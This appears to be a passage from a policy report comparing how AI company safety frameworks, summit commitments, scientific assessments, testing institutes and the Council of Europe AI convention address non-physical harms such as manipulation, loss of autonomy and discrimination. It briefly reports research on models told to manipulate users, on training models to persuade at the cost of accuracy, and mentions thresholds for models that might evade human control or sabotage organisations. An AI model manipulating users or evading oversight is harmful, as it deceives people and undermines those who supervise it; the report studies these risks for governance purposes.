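Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in harm on a severe scale. The company still labels this level exploratory.

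It has also developed tests, which King (2026) describes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. Nine studies involved more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded participants' views, then randomly assigned each person to a comparison group without AI, a model told to manipulate them, or a model not explicitly told to do so. Afterwards, the researchers recorded participants' views again and observed their behaviour, for example in simulated investments.

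The models used manipulative tactics most when told to. They were least effective on health, where the studies tracked which dietary supplements people preferred. Success in one subject did not predict success in another, so a company that tested only financial advice would learn little about manipulation in elections. King warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind has used the tests on Gemini 3 Pro and published the materials so that others can repeat the studies.

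This takes manipulation to "measured" on the coverage scale. However, the threshold covers only deliberate misuse. It would not include someone who loses autonomy by gradually handing over every decision to a helpful assistant, because nobody has manipulated them.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a lower threshold, the "tracked capability level", for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research institute GovAI, welcomes these levels because they lead to earlier safeguards. A lower threshold would suit manipulation well, but so far Google DeepMind has set one only for weapons and for models that might evade human control, though it may add others.

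The company also argues that the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation, together with society's ability to defend itself, counts against security measures that would hold back innovation. It still recommends the same security level for manipulation as for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its argument holds only if people notice a slow harm while they can still respond, but in the studies by Cheng, Sharma and their colleagues, users often preferred the answers that were bad for them.

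### Anthropic leaves manipulation to other policies

The fullest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for the automation of research. None covers the manipulation of users. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could describe a collapse of institutions, but no threshold corresponds to it.

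Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. Anthropic staff did co-write *Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowering conversations with Claude. But the scaling policy sets no limit on how common such conversations may become, so a tenfold increase would not by itself require Anthropic to act under that policy.

Anthropic goes further than its rivals on concentration of power. Its threshold for automated research applies to fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic recommends that, once this threshold is reached, every frontier developer should have controls that prevent even its chief executive from getting around the rules on using the model. This is only a recommendation for the industry, but Anthropic promises to analyse the risk in reports it publishes every three to six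 months. The threshold covers sudden shifts, so a company that gained influence over a government through twenty years of contracts would not cross it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance, called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced the framework in December 2025, but the description of the framework in its *Voluntary Commitments* does include it. Both companies therefore cover manipulation in the document they wrote for regulators, but not in the thresholds they chose for themselves.

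### Why small harms never cross the line

A large harm can stay below every threshold. Suppose ten companies each sell a chatbot with 50 million users, and each has promised to act if its product could cause 1,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one event. OpenAI's governance framework similarly gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "from a single incident" as an example of severe harm.

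Every year, 2% of users make a bad decision that they would not have made without the chatbot's flattering advice, such as breaking with a friend. Suppose they would pay $500 on average to undo it. Putting a price on a friendship is crude, but it makes the harm comparable with the threshold. The total harm in a year is then

H = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of people who use product i, pᵢ is the probability that it harms one of them during the year, sᵢ is the severity of that harm, and Σ means adding up the results for all ten products.

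| | One product | All ten products |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 500 million |
| Users harmed in a year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harm in a year | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Harm in the largest single event | $500 | $500 |

The ten products together cause five times the threshold amount of harm, but no company has to act because the threshold counts each product separately and counts only single events. Changing only one of these rules would not be enough. If companies counted a whole year's harm, each would still be $500 million short. If they added up all ten products but still looked for one event, the largest they would find is a quarrel costing $500. A yearly threshold would also apply to a monopoly with 500 million users but not to ten competitors with the same total number of users and the same effects.

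Thresholds can miss slow physical harm in the same way. If each chatbot raised its users' yearly risk of death by one in 100,000, perhaps through poor medical advice, it would cause about 500 deaths a year. All ten together would cause about 5,000, and each death could be a separate event.

Real frameworks are less rigid than the example. OpenAI's definition of severe harm "includes" the single-incident figure, so it could also cover other cases. Google DeepMind refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" but gives no figure and doesn't require the harm to come from one event, so its staff could in principle add up a million small harms from one model.

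They would find it harder to deal with harm spread across several companies. When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider which other models are available. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google DeepMind's model probably adds little risk. Each of the ten companies in the example could make the same argument about the other nine, and each would be partly right, because its users might switch to a rival. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they contribute little to the total. This is a better basis for adding up harm, but it covers only the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's policy.

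The formula also has weaknesses. It doesn't subtract the benefits to users who make better decisions with a chatbot's help. It counts a person twice if they use two chatbots, which is right only if both do harm. And it treats severity as fixed, although systemic harm may get worse as it spreads. For example, a court can check one brief with invented citations, but may have to stop checking if it receives a thousand.

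Companies would also have to detect the 2% effect. If 10% of people made such a decision in an ordinary year and chatbot use raised this to 12%, a trial would need roughly 3,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies had at least that many participants in total, so a big developer could run a trial of this size. But the trial would have to last a year, and companies now release new models every few months.

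### The Hiroshima code and the New Delhi commitments

Two other sets of promises rely less on thresholds. The G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic lists it among its related commitments.

The code covers more of the eight harms than the Seoul commitments do. It lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and threats to democratic values among the risks developers should consider when testing, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Developers should also report publicly on their models' effects on society, including discrimination, and help people recognise AI-generated content where technically feasible. But the code is vague. Developers should attend to the listed risks "as appropriate", and the code sets no level of bias or disinformation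 at which they must hold back a model.

India announced a second set of promises on 19 February 2026 (ThePrint, *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’*, 2026). Under the first promise in this set, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's technology ministry hopes the evidence will help governments "maximise benefits while mitigating risks", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The governments' own declaration in New Delhi did not mention risk, so the companies promised more on jobs than the governments did.

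Usage data doesn't measure job losses directly. If thousands of people ask a chatbot about bookkeeping, they could be bookkeepers working faster or employers who have dismissed their bookkeepers. To tell which, someone would have to combine the usage data with employment figures. The same kind of data could help monitor other slow harms, such as dependence, but the promise covers only jobs, skills, productivity and economic change.

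Under the second commitment, companies will test their systems more thoroughly across languages and cultural settings. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call this a clear though nonbinding requirement and credit it to years of research and advocacy. The commitment addresses one form of discrimination, worse service for speakers of less widely used languages. It does less about cultural homogenisation, because a model could answer in fluent Tamil and still give everyone much the same ideas.

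Companies remain free to choose their evaluation tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Two developers could therefore both meet the commitments and publish results that can't be compared.

### The White House framework and accord

The US government made two arrangements with AI developers in 2026. The first is a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, based on an executive order of 2 June. It was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the framework includes a 30-day review, during which a developer must keep its model in a high-security environment. Makers of open-weight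 models, which anyone can download, did not know whether they could submit theirs. While the text is secret, the public cannot check whether reviewers consider any non-physical harm.

The second is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

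These terms concern how a company supervises itself, regardless of the type of harm. An auditor could ask why a developer has no tiers for manipulation, or could check only whether the developer followed its own rules. The accord is likely to strengthen safeguards against the harms a company already covers and do little about other harms.

### What is known about compliance

Most of the evidence concerns whether companies have published frameworks, which is the easiest promise to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that three of the original sixteen signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had a framework when they made the Seoul commitments. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, twelve companies had published one. Some signatories had therefore missed the deadline, and the commitments include no penalty.

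Most evidence about what happens inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found several shortfalls, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. One of its remedies was to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but it also changed a rule it had found hard to follow.

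Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, or in some cases if it is confident that rivals are taking similar precautions. It reasons that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful ones get ahead.

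The other two companies have made similar reservations. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms that the risks have changed and says so publicly. Google DeepMind believes its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. These reservations don't clearly break the Seoul text, which allows companies to change their approach if they explain why. But competition can weaken even the firmest promises, which cover severe risks, and the promise on societal risks was never firm.

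All three companies have carried out or supported research on societal risks, in OpenAI's case the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues. They promised to prioritise such research, but nobody can judge whether they have without knowing how much they spend on it and on everything else.

### Coverage in the company commitments

The table uses the same scale and the same test for a duty as the comparison of the summits. The company frameworks column gives the highest level reached by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including in documents they wrote to comply with the law. The table leaves out the White House accord because its reported terms do not concern any particular harm. A general promise to study "societal risks" does not count as naming one of the eight harms.

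| Harm | Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Company frameworks, 2026 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | New Delhi company commitments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising treatment | Absent | Absent | Invoked as a value | Absent |
| Loss of autonomy | Absent | Absent (except through manipulation) | Invoked as a value | Absent |
| Manipulation and degraded public information | Tied to a duty (identifying AI-generated sound and images) | Measured (Google DeepMind) | Tied to a duty (identifying AI-generated content) | Absent |
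| Institutional erosion | Absent | Named as a risk (OpenAI, through manipulation only) | Named as a risk (threats to democratic values) | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Tied to a duty (Anthropic, sudden shifts only) | Absent | Absent |
| Discrimination | Absent | Absent | Tied to a duty (public reporting) | Tied to a duty (testing across languages) |
| Loss of work and its social role | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tied to a duty (publishing usage data) |
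| Cultural homogenisation | Absent | Absent | Invoked as a value | Invoked as a value |

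## What scientific assessments and government testing institutes examine

Company thresholds and government warnings both depend on what researchers choose to examine. Companies have set thresholds mainly for harms they know how to test for, and governments find it easier to sign a warning that scientists have already given. A delegate who wants a clause on failing courts must first convince the others that AI can make courts fail. If an assessment their own experts advised on already describes the problem, the delegates can discuss how to respond.

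Climate policy is the usual example of a scientific assessment preceding an international agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and two years later governments signed the UN's framework convention on climate change. Governments approve the summaries of the panel's reports line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. AI assessments have no such step, so governments can't strike out findings but haven't accepted them either.

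Diplomats also influence what scientists examine. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and in the 2026 edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) justify their focus partly by quoting the Bletchley sentence about "particular safety risks" at the frontier.

An assessment can make a harm easier to name in a summit text, but the host must also want to name it. The 2026 edition came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit, where the British government planned to showcase it. It had little visible effect on the summit's declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

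### Two editions of the safety report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the series from the start. The interim version was the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and the UK's AI Safety Institute hosted its secretariat. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, according to the UK government. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the second full edition.

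The 2025 edition covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and also had sections on bias, labour markets, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics they dropped.

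The new edition also drops the section on market concentration, although the footnote does not mention this. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, apparently expected the topic to be covered. In a foreword, he lists "concentration of power" among the subjects the new edition reviews, but the table of contents has no such chapter.

The narrower edition has two chapters on systemic risks. The one on labour markets continues from 2025, and the one on human autonomy is new. The edition no longer treats discrimination as a separate subject.

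Bengio and colleagues say they made the change to concentrate on the questions that scientists understand least, and to complement a new UN panel that would look at wider social effects. Both reasons are sensible, since researchers already know a good deal about bias. But "the frontier of capabilities" is an odd test to apply to harms to autonomy, because people can become dependent on a chatbot that is two years behind the frontier.

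The labour chapter covers jobs, wages and inequality. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no clear effect of AI on total employment. Other research found that employment fell among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and on one freelance platform writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. The chapter gives little attention to the other half of this harm on this report's list, the loss of the standing and company that people get from work.

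### The chapter on autonomy

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a narrower definition of autonomy that excluded most loss of skills.

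The chapter reports that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began using it. This understates the result. The original study, of colonoscopies in Poland, found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth. However, the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

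Evidence on everyday thinking is weaker. In a study of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but the scores were self-ratings. The link may also arise because people who dislike working through problems turn to AI more.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, has firmer support. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors if correcting them took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Another study found that writing with a chatbot's help shifted the opinions in people's text, and then their own opinions, towards the model's.

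The chapter's evidence on emotional dependence includes OpenAI's estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues put the second group at about 490,000 people, which implies about 700 million weekly users and just over a million people in the first group. Neither figure shows that ChatGPT caused these signs, since people in distress may seek it out. Studies have found conflicting effects of companion chatbots on loneliness, while specialist mental health chatbots have produced small to moderate improvements in depression.

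Nearly all of this concerns individuals over weeks or months. The chapter discusses society as a whole only in a few sentences near the end. Weaker decision-making could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, which might make institutions less accountable. Many individual losses could also accumulate across economic and political systems until they cross a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say researchers lack methods to detect or measure such effects.

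The writers knew about the subject, though they treated it briefly. Their group included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a short web page titled *International AI safety report 2026*. The page gives labour market risks as its only example of a systemic risk, so readers in a hurry may miss the autonomy chapter.

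### Whether "speculative" is a reason to wait

Society-wide effects remain speculative partly because methods for studying them are lacking. A study that finds no effect is weak evidence of absence unless it would probably have detected a real one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is weakening its citizens' judgement, and it commissions a study that never gives a false alarm and would detect a real effect 80% of the time. If the study finds nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 17%. If the study would detect a real effect only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. Research on autonomy across whole societies is much closer to the 5% case.

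Bengio and colleagues write that the gap exists because researchers disagree about what autonomy means when people use AI, many of the habits are new, and companies hold the records of how people use their systems. Funding probably matters too. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million, and in May 2024 it announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", a field that includes deepfakes and cyberattacks as well as slower harms. The two sums cover different periods and purposes, but they give some idea of priorities.

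A risk can receive attention even when it is speculative. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. According to the same report, it is still difficult to judge how far material obstacles, such as getting equipment, would stop those novices. Loss of control also has a full chapter, although Bengio and colleagues think current systems lack the capabilities to cause it.

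A fair objection to this comparison is that an engineered pandemic could kill millions within months, and a developer can respond to that risk by making its model refuse certain questions. Nobody knows of an equivalent response for a country whose citizens are slowly getting worse at making decisions. Requiring people to do tasks without AI would take away real benefits, and users would resist it. Better measurement might also find little effect, as the national employment studies did.

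These arguments are good reasons to delay strict rules, but not to delay research. Waiting makes the research harder, because a country in which nearly everyone uses AI has no obvious comparison group. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose bad policies, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Waiting is riskier than usual when harms are slow, because the proof may not arrive unless someone starts collecting data now.

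### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The safety report left the wider effects to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess the science of AI without prescribing policy, according to CADE. It has 40 members, who serve "in their personal capacity", according to the United Nations. Their terms last three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The United States voted against appointing them in February 2026, although two of the 40 are American.

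The same resolution covers the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all 193 UN member states. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published on 1 July, covers most of what the safety report had dropped. It discusses bias, privacy and environmental damage, but mentions copyright only in passing. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so it was probably easy to divide the work between the two reports.

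The panel also examines several harms that the safety report barely covers. It warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The panel asks whether jobs will offer fair pay, autonomy and "a reliable path to social dignity". It also warns that cultures could become more alike when developers train models mostly on material from dominant languages.

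The panel's fullest treatment of a non-physical harm concerns public information, where it distinguishes three effects. "Epistemic erosion" is a gradual loss of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage dishonest people gain from the existence of deepfakes, because they can dismiss real evidence as fake. A politician caught on tape, for example, could benefit this way without ever using AI. "Synthetic consensus" is machine-made content that simulates public agreement.

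The panel is more careful in some places than in others. It states in one passage that there are "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but acknowledges in a later case study that experts dispute some examples of AI-enabled interference. The case study includes Romania's presidential election, which the country's constitutional court annulled, and describes platform amplification as one of several contested factors there. The safety report more cautiously describes the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), co-chair Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. The consensus on elections seems to have been looser than her statement suggests.

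One of the panel's seven domains has autonomy in its title, but that part of the report is mostly about languages, children, companion chatbots and mental health. Some of the best evidence is on education. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but worse when researchers later tested them. A tutoring version that gave hints improved practice by 127% and reduced the later loss. This suggests that a product's design can determine whether its users keep their skills.

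Institutional erosion remains the largest gap. The panel does not examine how courts or ministries might lose the ability to do their own work. It may do so later, since it has mentioned legal and judicial systems as a possible subject for one of its thematic briefs. It does discuss public trust, the finances of journalism, and opaque decisions that people cannot challenge in court. The last resembles the denial of a hearing in the Dutch benefits scandal.

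The panel has a wider mandate than the safety report but reaches much the same conclusion about how AI's effects on individuals lead to effects on society. It says the way personal use of AI affects civic participation and social cohesion is "poorly understood", and finds that existing evidence captures snapshots but not "the cumulative trajectory".

The table compares the two assessments on the scale used throughout this report.

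| Harm | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising treatment | Absent | Named as a risk (unexplained decisions) |
| Loss of autonomy | Measured, without a duty (individuals) | Measured, without a duty (learning) |
| Manipulation and degraded public information | Measured, without a duty | Measured, without a duty |
| Institutional erosion | Named as a risk | Named as a risk (mainly through public information) |
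| Concentration of power | Named as a risk (in a foreword) | Measured, without a duty (computing power and models) |
| Discrimination | Named as a risk (weaker performance in some languages) | Measured, without a duty |
| Loss of work and its social role | Measured, without a duty (jobs and wages) | Measured, without a duty |
| Cultural homogenisation | Absent | Named as a risk |

At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Such a report can put pressure on governments mainly by making it harder for them to claim ignorance. Albert Rösti spoke at the Geneva Dialogue within a week of the launch, and one of the threats he named was disinformation, which the panel had just written about at length. But the coalition he represented had campaigned on such issues for years.

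The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The Geneva summit is a month later, so Swiss drafters could still use the report's findings if they finalize their text closer to the summit than the drafters in Paris and New Delhi did.

### What the UK institute stopped examining

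Scientific assessments summarise existing research. Government testing institutes can produce new evidence, and some get access to models before the public does. Britain's institute, the best known, has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. The UN panel notes that government experts generally see the test data that companies choose to share.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said that the institute's work would not change.

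The announcement did mark a change, at least for discrimination. A year earlier, the institute had described a test of whether a language model's career advice varied with a person's sex and social class. Equality and data protection regulators know the law better, so a government may reasonably leave such tests to them, although they do not usually see a model before its release.

The safety report dropped bias as a subject a year after the institute took its new name, and the institute's staff helped run the report's secretariat. The published reasons do not indicate that the first decision led to the second. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the report's content, and they cite the Bletchley text, an extensive consultation and the UN panel.

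### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The institute still studies non-physical harms. Its research agenda of May 2025 includes "human influence", meaning the ways AI might persuade, deceive or manipulate people. In its largest published study on the subject, researchers from the institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both figures are relative increases in how far participants' opinions moved, not the share of participants who changed their minds. The same techniques made the models' claims less accurate.

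The UN panel's report repeats the 51% and 27% figures. Within months, a national institute's finding had reached an assessment written for every UN member state, which is how the system is supposed to work. The finding also matters for policy because it links persuasiveness to developers' choices more than to model size. If size were the main source, only a few companies could produce such persuasive models, and regulators would know which companies to watch.

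The institute reported on emotional reliance in December 2025. A third of the roughly 2,000 British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and about 4% did so every day. Its researchers also looked at an online forum for users of companion chatbots. When the service broke down, posts rose sharply, and some users described anxiety, low mood and disturbed sleep. The posts show that withdrawal-like reactions occur but not how common they are, because people who post on such a forum are likely to be unusually attached to their chatbots.

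Institute staff also worked on a month-long randomised trial in which researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. The researchers found signs of growing attachment but no clear benefit to users' wellbeing.

All this work concerns how AI affects individuals. To find out how persuasive models affect a country's elections, the institute would also need research on parties, newspapers and electoral authorities, and a team that specialises in testing models is not well placed to do that research alone.

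### What the international network tests

Institutes from nine countries and the EU launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. One of its main purposes is to make their tests comparable, so that a result from Singapore means the same thing in London. Its first three joint exercises were:

- November 2024: one model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts that are not in a given text, and its performance in several languages
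- early 2025: two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, against requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards
- July 2025: AI agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity tasks

The second exercise is relevant to discrimination because a model whose safeguards fail in Telugu serves Telugu speakers worse. It also touched on privacy and intellectual property, two subjects that the safety report later dropped. None of the three exercises examined persuasion, dependence or loss of skill.

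The way the institutes run joint tests partly explains why they do not test for dependence. In a joint test, each institute gives a model the same tasks and compares the answers, which it can do in a few weeks. To test dependence, the institutes would have to follow people in several countries for months, using questionnaires that work equally well in Nairobi and Seoul. They could do this, but it would be more expensive.

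Politics has also narrowed what the network examines. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre has still tested one non-physical harm, reporting that autumn that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The same method could measure political slant in American models, but the government instructed the centre to look specifically at foreign influence.

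In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name would fit research on slow social harms as well as it fits research on weapons. The UN panel describes the network and similar forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggests that a UN platform could host more continuous discussions. Such a platform would include many countries that have no testing institute, but it would still need institutes to do the testing.

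## Treaties and laws that already name dignity, autonomy and democracy

Bengio and colleagues call the effects of weakened autonomy on whole societies "highly speculative", yet lawyers have already written rules against some of them. Because human rights law already protects dignity, free opinion and independent courts, the lawyers only had to show that these protections should still apply when a machine is involved, without proving that AI was doing any damage. The rules range from a treaty that is not yet in force to EU laws under which a large company could owe billions of euros.

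### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States and Japan.

Articles 5 and 7 come closest to the harms on this report's list. Article 5 requires each party to have measures that seek to ensure AI systems "are not used to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions". It also mentions judicial independence and access to justice, and its second paragraph protects people's ability to form opinions freely. Article 7, a single sentence, requires measures to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy".

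The word "effectiveness" matters in Article 5 because an institution can stay independent and still lose the ability to do its work. No summit declaration explicitly protects institutions' effectiveness. But the phrase "used to undermine" could limit the article to deliberate attacks, such as election interference. A judge who signs AI-written rulings to save time isn't using AI to undermine the court, even if the court gets worse as a result. Article 16 fits this case better because it requires parties to assess and reduce "adverse impacts" on democracy and the rule of law, whether or not anyone intended them.

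The word "dehumanisation" appears in the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued alongside the convention, but not in the convention itself. According to the report's paragraph on Article 7, AI activities "should not lead to the dehumanization of individuals". Nor should they weaken people's agency, treat people as "mere data points", or make AI systems seem human in ways that conflict with human dignity. The phrase "mere data points" describes how officials treated the Dutch families they investigated because of a score. The warning about human-seeming machines fits Kim and McGill's findings, although the drafters do not mention such research.

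This is the clearest statement on dehumanisation in any of the texts compared here, but its legal force is weak. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The drafters did not intend to create new human rights, and the phrase "adopt or maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has. A country whose constitution protects dignity could claim to comply with Article 7 without changing its laws. That flexibility made it easier for countries with very different legal systems to agree, and some of them may already have adequate laws.

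The later articles require that people affected by an AI system get enough information to contest decisions that it made or "substantially informed", and that they can complain to an authority. Parties must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Under these rules, parents in the Dutch case could have demanded the reasons for their treatment. The tax authority might have replied that the score only selected files for inspection and that officials made the decisions. A court would then have had to decide what "substantially informed" means.

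### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

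The convention's rules are looser for private companies than for public authorities. A state must apply the convention to its own offices and to contractors acting for them. For all other companies, it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says may be voluntary. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Lund University legal scholar Stoyanova attributes the way the treaty handles public and private actors partly to its negotiation within the Council of Europe. Norway has chosen to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. A companion chatbot that made its users dependent could therefore face binding rules in one country and a voluntary code in another.

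### Signed by 21, ratified by one

As of 23 October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 member states that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

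*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the delay. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but has so far mainly sent a signal. Governments improve their reputations by signing, while ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new laws. Signing does have some legal effect, because signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify.

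Suppose the convention were in force and a welfare office stopped people's benefits because of a score that nobody could explain. A national oversight body could act, since each party must create or designate one and give it the powers it needs. Other parties could raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations but, as Portfolio notes, is not a court and does not impose sanctions. The convention would not let a claimant sue the state in an international court, but in a Council of Europe country they might be able to take a case to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

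### How HUDERIA works

Article 16 requires governments to assess the effects of AI systems but doesn't prescribe a method. In November 2024 the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted one called HUDERIA, short for a risk and impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments may use it, adapt it or ignore it. For the welfare office's scoring program, the four steps could go like this:

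1. **Context-based risk analysis.** A team describes what the program is for, what data it uses and where staff will rely on it. The team would probably see a high risk here, because claimants depend on the money and cannot go to a competing office. It might conclude that the office should not use such a program at all.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies the people whom the program could affect and consults them. Claimants might explain that the office's letters never give a reason, which a developer would be unlikely to know.
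3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team rates each possible harm by its seriousness, the number of people affected, how reversible it is and how likely it is. Losing one payment may be reversible, but losing a home because of it may not be.
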